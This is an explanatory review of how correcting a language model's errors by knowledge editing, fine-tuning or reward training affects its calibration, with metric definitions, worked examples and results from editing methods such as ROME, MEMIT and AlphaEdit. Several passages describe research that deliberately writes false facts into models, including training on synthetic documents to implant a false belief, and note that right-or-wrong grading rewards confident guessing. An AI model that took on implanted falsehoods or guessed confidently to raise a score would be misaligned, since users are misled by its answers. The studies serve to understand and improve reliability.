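# Does correcting a language model's specific errors change how confident it is in general?

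## Errors, corrections and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. When it gives wrong answers, developers can change a small part of the model, train it on the right answers, train it to say "I don't know", or reward right answers over wrong ones.

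A correction targets particular answers, but whether it also changes the model's confidence in its other answers matters because people and software act on that confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one signals which of its answers are wrong. They reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

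### How a model comes to answer wrongly

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Suppose a model answers "the Stone Roses". The correct answer is Oasis.

Perhaps the model never learned the fact. Pretraining favours a plausible continuation over a true one, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so when the fact is missing, the most probable continuation is still a fluent sentence that names some band. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. The paper proves that, for facts of this kind, a pretrained model whose probabilities fit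 its training text well will err at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear there exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids these errors, but its probabilities no longer fit the training text well.

Often, though, the model has encoded the fact it fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it within its original passage, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and two directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Recall depends partly on the direction of the question. A model may correctly name the Boardwalk as the place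 where Oasis first played and still fail when asked which band first played there.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, traced many such failures to the very start of the answer. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Because the token gives away part of the answer, a corrected error does not by itself prove that the model had stored the fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also describe models that have the relevant information but follow a statistically stronger association instead. A strong association between Manchester, the club's city, and some other band could cause the error here.

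A model may also be highly confident in a wrong answer. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call a wrong answer a delusion when the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers on the same dataset. How common delusions are depends heavily on how confidence is measured. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia set TriviaQA, they made up about a quarter of all errors by token probability and 69% by one method of asking the model how sure it was. The researchers also trained models on facts about invented entities and mixed in wrong answers. Delusions increased faster when the wrong answers agreed with one another than when they were scattered. So if many web pages credited the Stone Roses with that gig, an error of this kind would be likely. Bad data cannot explain all such errors, however, since Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in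 *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found models giving wrong answers with high certainty even where they had the correct knowledge.

The last kind of error is a slip in reasoning. A one-step trivia question leaves little room for it, but a question like "How old was the singer at that gig?" leaves more, because a model can have both dates right and subtract wrongly. In *EngTrace*, by Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), domain experts read 137 wrong answers that four models gave to engineering problems. Calculation errors were the most common category for each model, ahead of wrong formulas and wrong set-ups. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, by Yang and Li (2026), adapts a taxonomy of student errors that also separates slips in otherwise sound work from knowledge gaps and from misconceptions.

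### Ways to correct an answer

Knowledge editing makes a model state a chosen fact by changing a small part of its weights (the numbers it computes with) or by adding an entry to a memory or a prompt. In the running example, a developer would supply the text "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club is" and the target "Oasis". Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) compare three methods in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*. ROME finds and rewrites the weights most closely tied to the fact. MEND uses small helper networks to adjust an update to the whole model. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Editors also want locality, which means that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. The edits in this research are often false. For example, Hasegawa and colleagues edited models to give Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship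 as Syrian. This provides a clear old answer and a clear new one to compare, but it doesn't correct a mistake.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler method. Developers train a finished model further on example questions paired with the desired responses. In this case, the example is the Boardwalk question followed by "Oasis".

The same procedure can teach a model to decline to answer. The method in *Deep Learning for Physicists* is to ask a question several times in different wordings and, if the model does not reliably return the right answer, fine-tune it to respond "I don't know". Xu and colleagues replaced wrong answers with "I don't know" and trained models on the result. The models learned to decline more readily on questions where they had made ordinary errors than on those where they had shown delusions, which are wrong answers given with high confidence.

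Reward and penalty work differently, because the model produces the training material. It generates several answers to the same question, and a checker scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. If every attempt at the Boardwalk question is wrong, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from it, so this kind of correction can fix only errors that the model sometimes avoids. Some newer rewards also score the model's stated confidence.

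Scoring also affects whether guessing raises a model's expected score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving the correct answer, "Oasis". If a correct answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*) for answering. This is higher than the 0 points for abstaining only if *p* is above 0.9.

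The kind of error should guide the choice of correction. Calderon and colleagues argue that developers should address missing facts by changing pretraining, for example with wider data or a larger model, and failures of recall by improving the training that follows. A developer who sees only the wrong answer "the Stone Roses" cannot tell which kind of error produced it.

### Three signs of confidence

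Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. Stated confidence is what the model reports, in words or as a number, when someone asks how sure it is ("I am 80% sure it was Oasis"). The third sign of confidence is behaviour, which means abstaining (declining to answer) or hedging. Chatbot users see only the model's text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so they rely on stated confidence and behaviour. Researchers and systems with access to the model's internals can also use token probabilities.

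A model's token probability and its stated confidence can differ widely. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both on the same questions in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options, the models were right 16–29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probability. On four easier benchmarks, the two measures were often about equally well calibrated, and sometimes stated confidence was better calibrated. These are small models, and the large gap appeared on the benchmark where they were least accurate.

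Researchers have not settled which of the two signs of confidence is more trustworthy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reach opposite conclusions and shows that the result can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. Some evidence also suggests that the two signs have separate sources inside a model. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction in that space that tracks accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the one that tracks stated confidence. If so, training could change the confidence a model states without changing its internal estimate of its own accuracy.

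How an answer is presented also affects a model's stated confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models an answer as either the model's own or the user's, and asked for their confidence in it as a percentage. Confidence in the same answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own. A study that presents answers differently before and after a correction could therefore find a change in confidence that the correction did not cause.

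### Measuring confidence against accuracy

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence (often ten bins, each ten points wide) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, so bins with more answers count for more. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because ECE uses the absolute value, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Hasegawa and colleagues add a signed version, confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that one choice about how to normalise token probabilities changed ECE by 0.149 on average, so modest differences between papers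 may mean very little.

Training after pretraining can change a model's expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six models with their pretrained versions on the exam benchmark MMLU. The finished assistants, in their normal chat format, were about 5 points more accurate, but their ECE was about 16 points worse. This comparison measures the effect of a whole stage of training, so it is weak evidence about what happens when specific errors are corrected.

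The Brier score works on single answers. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. A model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but its Brier score is lowest only when its probabilities match the true frequencies.

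Unlike the previous two numbers, AUROC isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model that adds ten points to every confidence it states keeps the same AUROC.

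AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer alone, the two most confident answers, and so on through the full set. A lower AURC is better. Luo and colleagues stress that good calibration does not guarantee a good AURC, nor the reverse. A model that simply declines some questions gives only one point on the curve, its error rate at the share of questions it answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares error rates between methods that answer the same share of questions.

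### A worked example

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is the gap between 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, or 0.30. The example is realistic, since *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that small instruction-tuned models tend to report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

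Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right, a gap of 30 points between confidence and accuracy. A developer then corrects 20 of the 40 errors. The model still states 90% every time but now gets 80 right, so the gap on these questions shrinks to 10 points. On 100 new questions of the same difficulty, it states 90% and gets 60 right, and the gap is still 30 points. A study that tested only the original questions would report a large improvement in calibration, even though the model expresses the same confidence as before. Measuring whether confidence has changed in general requires held-out questions, which played no part in the correction.

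On the fresh set, the model could close the gap in two ways without getting any more answers right. It could state 60% confidence on every question. Its ECE would then be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Or it could state 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Its ECE would again be zero, but its AUROC would be higher. Of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575, and 750 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

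| Question set and stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set after correction, 90% on all | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fresh set, 90% on all | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fresh set, 60% on all | 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fresh set, 90% on half and 30% on half | 60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

(For AURC, answers with equal confidence stand in random order.)

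A model that lowers its stated confidence from 90% to 60% on every answer shows blanket caution. A model that instead states 90% on some answers and 30% on others shows selective caution, because its confidence falls mainly on the wrong answers. Its average confidence drops from 90% to 37.5% on wrong answers, but only to 75% on right ones. Both changes improve the Brier score, so a better score after a correction is not enough to tell which kind of caution the model has acquired.

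The difference affects which answers a user accepts. If she accepts only answers with a stated confidence above 50%, she accepts all 100 under blanket caution, including 40 errors. Under selective caution, she accepts 50, including 5 errors, but rejects 15 correct answers.

There are four views of how correcting a language model's error affects its confidence on other questions. The correction may change only the targeted fact and leave the model's confidence in everything else unchanged. It may teach the model how to respond when it never learned the answer, either by guessing confidently or by saying "I don't know". Grading the model's mistakes may teach it to judge its own reliability, which should make it more cautious on new questions it is likely to get wrong. Or training on errors may change the model's character as a whole, including its confidence.

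## The view that a correction changes only the targeted fact

Most work on knowledge editing assumes that a language model stores facts in its weights as separable associations. On this view, a developer can change which band the model says first played at the Boardwalk club without affecting its belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and an edit that affects other facts was made badly. Correcting the model's answer from "the Stone Roses" to "Oasis" therefore teaches it about one club but nothing about its own reliability. Its confidence on every other question should not change, so the correction should not produce blanket or selective caution.

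*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced ROME, provides much of the evidence for separable storage. The researchers traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), running the model three times on each. The first run used a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, then measured how much of the probability of the right answer, here "Seattle", this recovered. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that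 processes tokens one by one) accounted for most of the effect at that token. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

### A ROME edit, step by step

The developer first picks a layer to edit, which in practice is a preset. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, based on averaged tracing results.

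ROME uses that layer whatever the fact.

Within the layer, the edit changes only *W*, the second of the two matrices in the feed-forward block. ROME treats *W* as a memory that maps keys to values. A key *k* is a list of numbers that represents a subject, and a value *v* encodes the information stored about that subject. For every stored pair, *Wk* is close to *v*.

ROME computes the key for the Boardwalk club, $k_*$, by placing the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the inputs to *W* at the name's last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model complete "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club is" with "Oasis". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Boardwalk club is a", so that the model still identifies it as a club.

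The last step is a least-squares problem. Let *K* and *V* hold the existing keys and values. ROME looks for the new matrix $\hat W$ that minimises $\|\hat W K - V\|$ while mapping $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C = KK^{\top}$, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a single column times a single row, hence "rank-one". Multiplying it by the key *k* of some other subject gives the change in what the layer recalls there:

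$$(\hat W-W)\,k=(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key, so the full change applies. If a key has no overlap with the edited key, the numerator is zero and nothing changes. Locality therefore depends on different subjects having keys that overlap little.

The formula also has a weakness, because the key represents the subject rather than the question. "When did the Boardwalk club open?" produces much the same key as the edited question, so the layer's output changes there too. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*. They trained small models on artificial facts about 200 entities, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned, and then applied ROME. The edited models kept their original answers at least 99% of the time for facts that shared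 only the relation with the edited one, but only 17–57% of the time, depending on the model, for facts that shared its subject.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well on GPT-J for up to 10 edits but was degrading by 32. Their own method, MEMIT, solves for a whole batch of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference, ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT accepts a least-squares fit. The change to each layer is

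$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the new keys, *R* is the gap between the values the developer wants and those the layer now gives, and $C_0$ stands for the keys of existing knowledge. A larger weight on $C_0$ protects old facts better and fits new ones less closely.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid that trade-off. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, $K_0$, and allows only changes $\Delta$ to a layer's weights $W$ for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Then $(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer's output for every sampled fact stays the same. To enforce this, AlphaEdit projects each change onto directions in which the sampled keys have no component. Few such directions exist, so in practice it also includes directions in which the keys' components are very small. The guarantee is therefore approximate and covers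 only the sampled facts.

### What the standard tests measure

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Edit success measures whether the model now prefers the new answer, and the paraphrase test measures whether it still does when the question is reworded. The locality test checks that the model's answers about similar subjects haven't changed. For example, if an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball.

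On CounterFact, a widely used set of deliberately false edits, each test compares two probabilities. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It passes the locality test if, for a neighbouring subject, the true answer is still more probable than the edit's new answer. Random guessing would score 50%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiments with 2,000 edits and obtained nearly the same scores, then continued to 10,000 edits.

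| Method, model and number of edits | Edit success | Paraphrase | Locality before | Locality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL, single edits | 100.0% | 96.4% | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| ROME, GPT-J, 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 83.5% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J, 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 83.5% | 73.7% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B, 2,000 (Fang and colleagues) | 98.9% | 94.2% | 89.5% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B, 5,000 (Suresh and Hariharan) | 49.0% | 49.7% | 89.5% | 49.5% |

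A single ROME edit comes close to changing only the targeted fact, but large numbers of edits do not. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that locality declines continuously as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulate in GPT-J. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 8B's score on the exam benchmark MMLU had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Losses this large are damage to the model, and there is no reason to interpret them as increased caution. AlphaEdit also largely failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose internal layout doesn't match the method's assumptions.

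None of the three tests measures calibration. Suppose that before the edit a model gives "basketball" 90% and "baseball" 1% for Kobe Bryant, and afterwards 30% and 20%. It passes the locality test both times, although its confidence in the right answer has fallen sharply. The ROME paper reports that the average margin between the two answers for neighbouring subjects narrowed from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points in GPT-2 XL. This may reflect a change in confidence, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. Hasegawa and colleagues made that comparison when they measured calibration after edits.

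Success at inserting false facts also doesn't reliably predict success at correcting mistakes. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that earlier work found it easier to insert a falsehood than to correct a mistaken belief. One MEMIT experiment came closer to real correction by writing 10,000 true answers from the question set zsRE into GPT-J, which had answered only 26.4% of those questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.7% on those questions and 89.7% on reworded versions, while accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

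This is good evidence that mass correction can leave other answers unchanged, but it is weaker than it looks. The ROME paper warns that zsRE's unrelated questions are an insensitive test because they come from a huge range of facts, while damage is most likely among facts closely related to the corrected ones. The model's confidence could also change even if its accuracy doesn't.

### Facts that ought to change too

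A good correction should leave unrelated facts alone but update facts that follow from the corrected one. If a model knows that the Boardwalk is in Manchester and learns that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it should also answer "Manchester" when asked which city the gig was in. Cohen and colleagues studied such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Takahashi and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that current editing methods cannot consistently produce these further changes.

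When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. They acknowledge that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims that have no basis in evidence.

Correcting a model's belief can leave it without an answer. A model that believed the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk may, once it learns otherwise, have no idea where they did play it, and should then say "I don't know". *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that includes such cases. Models are told about an invented event, such as Lionel Messi's transfer from Inter Miami to Inter Milan, and asked what follows. Messi's league becomes Serie A, while the captain of Inter Miami, a post Messi had held, becomes unknown because the event names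 no successor.

The correct answer to 797 of the 2,171 factual test questions was "unknown." When the prompt included the event, GPT-4 answered 63.6% of these correctly, compared with 79.9% of the others. GPT-J answered 28.2% and 63.9% correctly. Of the six models, only GPT-3.5 did better on the "unknown" questions than on the others. Models seem to have difficulty working out what an event affects. On questions that required a background fact, GPT-4 could recall the fact 95.7% of the time but answered only 62.0% of the questions correctly.

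These results concern edits in the prompt. Peng and colleagues left out ROME and related methods, which edit single subject–relation–object facts and do not suit whole events. The only method they tried that changes a model's weights was fine-tuning on the event's text, and the three open models they fine-tuned answered under 5% of the factual questions correctly. Still, the test shows that a justified loss of confidence after a correction would affect only the few questions that the new information makes uncertain, and would come from the content of the correction rather than from being corrected.

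### Edits against an ideal reasoner

Philosophers have long asked how far doubt should spread. Hase and colleagues argue that model editing is a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. They use a Bayesian standard, in which beliefs come in degrees and how much evidence shifts them depends on what the agent already believed.

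An edit request leaves out most of what a rational agent would need to revise its beliefs. For example, "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence, so there is no way to judge how much weight it deserves. An edit's consequences may also be ambiguous. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, it would be unclear whether both were American or both Canadian.

Whether one error should make an agent doubt its other beliefs depends on where the error came from. If a wrong date came from a careless encyclopedia, the agent has reason to doubt other dates from the same source, but an isolated slip gives it little reason to doubt anything else. An edit that supplies only a prompt and a new answer doesn't include the information needed to distinguish these cases.

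Another problem is that a model's token probabilities can differ from its stated confidence. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit could raise the token probability of *Cowboy Carter* as Beyoncé's last album from 80% to 95% without changing the model's stated confidence.

To measure the shortfall, they trained a small language model (83 million parameters) from scratch on artificial text describing 100,000 facts from Wikidata, an open database. Some facts made others likely; for example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. A Bayesian model based on counts of the same statements served as the ideal reasoner. It treated each edit as a stated amount of new evidence. The researchers then edited the language model using rank-one fine-tuning, which earlier studies had found competitive with ROME.

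One edit changed the place where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal reasoner then changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not. In all cases where the ideal reasoner changed its answer to a dependent question, the edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question but matched the ideal reasoner on the dependent question just 1% of the time. The average gap between the model's and the ideal reasoner's probabilities on dependent questions grew from 0.34 to 0.59. On the same kinds of question about other subjects, the gaps hardly changed, with one going from 0.21 to 0.20 and the other staying at 0.34.

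That last result is the most direct support here for the claim that an edit doesn't change confidence elsewhere, since a general drift towards caution would probably have widened or narrowed those gaps. The dependent questions show a drawback, because the edit stayed local even where a rational agent would have changed its mind. But the model was tiny and had memorised its text without learning what "not" or "or" mean, so a larger one might do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge.

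The effects of longer training on a falsehood can spread further than those of a single edit. In one set of experiments, Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were trained on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented one false claim as true, such as that cake batter needs frozen butter. A probe (a simple classifier) then estimated from each model's internal state how much probability the model assigned to various statements. In the smaller model, the change spread to related beliefs but also shifted unrelated ones. Unrelated beliefs stayed mostly stable in the larger model, but the change spread clearly to related beliefs for only one of three falsehoods.

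Both models also separated plainly true statements from plainly false ones less sharply than before. In the larger model, this was mainly because true statements received lower probabilities, which is nearly the opposite of selective caution. Training on mathematical reasoning had the same kind of effect, though training on neutral dialogue did not, so false training data may not be the only cause. The sets of statements were small, and probes don't measure token probability or stated confidence.

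### A stored fact or a reflex

The main objection to the separable-fact view is that an edit may not store a fact at all. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that editing methods search for the smallest change that makes the model give a chosen answer, much as an adversarial attack searches for the smallest change to an input that fools a classifier. That objective doesn't favour meaning over a shortcut, so an edit could simply make the model produce a particular word whenever a particular name appears.

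Researchers tested nine model-editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits on each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then had the edited model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On a version of CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of the ordinary prompts and to 73.1% of the negated ones. When they instead edited in statements of the form "is not English", the model still answered "English" to the ordinary prompt 83.0% of the time.

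Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, the same Llama model gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts. The negation test is also flawed, because Darrieux was French, so "is not English" is true and a model without any edit might well complete the prompt that way.

Their other test avoids this difficulty by asking the model whether the edited statement is true or false. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer for 93.4% of the CounterFact edits but judged the matching statement correctly for only 37.3%. None of the other eight methods did better. Hase and colleagues saw the same split in their small model, which learned where Coates had studied but did not label the sentence saying so as true.

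If an edit works like a reflex, linking a name to a word, it still should not make the model more cautious in general, because that link carries no information about the model's reliability. But it could make the model overconfident on related questions. Takahashi and colleagues cite work in which edited models gave the new answer an inappropriately high probability on more complex questions. After such an edit, a model might answer "Oasis" with great confidence when asked about the last band to play the Boardwalk.

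## The view that corrections teach a model how to answer what it does not know

An edit gives a model one new fact, whereas fine-tuning gives it thousands of questions with answers, from which it can learn a general way of responding as well as the facts. On this view, only the way of responding carries over to other questions. Suppose a model doesn't know which band first played at the Boardwalk club. Training it to answer "Oasis" also trains it to name some band whenever it doesn't know the right one, while training it to answer "I don't know" makes it more likely to decline in such cases. The effect should appear mainly on unfamiliar questions, meaning those whose answers the model did not learn in pretraining.

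### How copying right answers could teach guessing

The best-known version of the argument comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who presented it in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. As The Decoder reported, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that uses the graph to produce answers. If a training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, the graph already contains the answer, and the model only learns to report it. If a question asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph has no entry for *Solo*, the model learns to make up an answer, even though the answer in the training data is correct.

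Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that when a model lacks a fact, training it on the right answer can have two effects. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, and learn to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. Developers fine-tune models so that they will generalise, and they can't see which facts a model lacks, so they can't easily avoid the second effect.

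An earlier post, by Gao (2021), *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, put the point in terms of calibration. Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy demonstrations. Let *h* stand for a piece of information that the human demonstrator has and the model lacks. A model that copies perfectly produces the text *x* with probability

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this sum is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* from the model's guesses and then writing as if that value were known. In the running example, the demonstrator knows that the band was Oasis and writes a flat statement. The model picks a band at random, weighted by plausibility, then writes the flat statement a demonstrator would have written about that band. Over many samples, the spread of bands may reflect the model's uncertainty quite well, but a user who sees only one answer can't see that spread. Copying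 could therefore leave token probabilities fairly well calibrated while making the wording overconfident.

Conversely, if the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model will copy hesitation it doesn't need. In Gao's example, a model is better at mental arithmetic than the people it copies, so it uses a calculator too often.

The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* points out that training answers are harder to write when they include "I don't know" in the right places, because the writer must know what the model knows as well as what is true. The post adds another possible cause of overconfidence. In pretraining, every text comes from outside the model and may contain new information, so the model learns to rely on earlier sentences when it predicts later ones. When it generates text, it relies on its own inventions in the same way. A model that has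 just written "the Stone Roses" would continue as though a reliable source had supplied the name. If this is right, some overconfidence would remain even if the model already knew every answer it was trained on.

Schulman's remedy was to first fine-tune the model on examples that express uncertainty, so that it learns how to express it, and then use rewards and penalties to teach it when to do so. Goldberg agreed that rewards are necessary, because invented answers are usually wrong and will score badly in the long run.

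The argument had little experimental support at the time. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, had found the opposite. Its supervised models made things up less often than both the base models and the models trained further with human feedback. Another reader replied that supervised training beat human feedback on this measure only at the largest model size. The InstructGPT figures also come from tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, whereas Goldberg's argument is about questions a model must answer from memory.

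### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a prediction and tested it. Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's responses are from the desired ones. For a familiar question, the pretrained model already connects the question with its answer, so training can lower the loss by strengthening that connection. For an unfamiliar question there is little to strengthen. The model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with questions of this sort. The best single response of that kind is what Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess":

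$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}(y)=\arg\min_{P(y)}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y),s_i\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is the desired response or the reward for it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The formula gives the single distribution over responses $y$ that minimizes the total loss when the model uses it for every unfamiliar question. The guess is blind because the question $x_i$ does not appear in the loss.

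Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired response. If a model has to guess without using the question, its total loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies of the responses in the data. Suppose a developer labels 700 of 1,000 unfamiliar questions "I don't know" and gives band names as the answers to the other 300. The best blind guess is then "I don't know" 70% of the time and some band name 30% of the time. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would default to this guess on new unfamiliar questions too.

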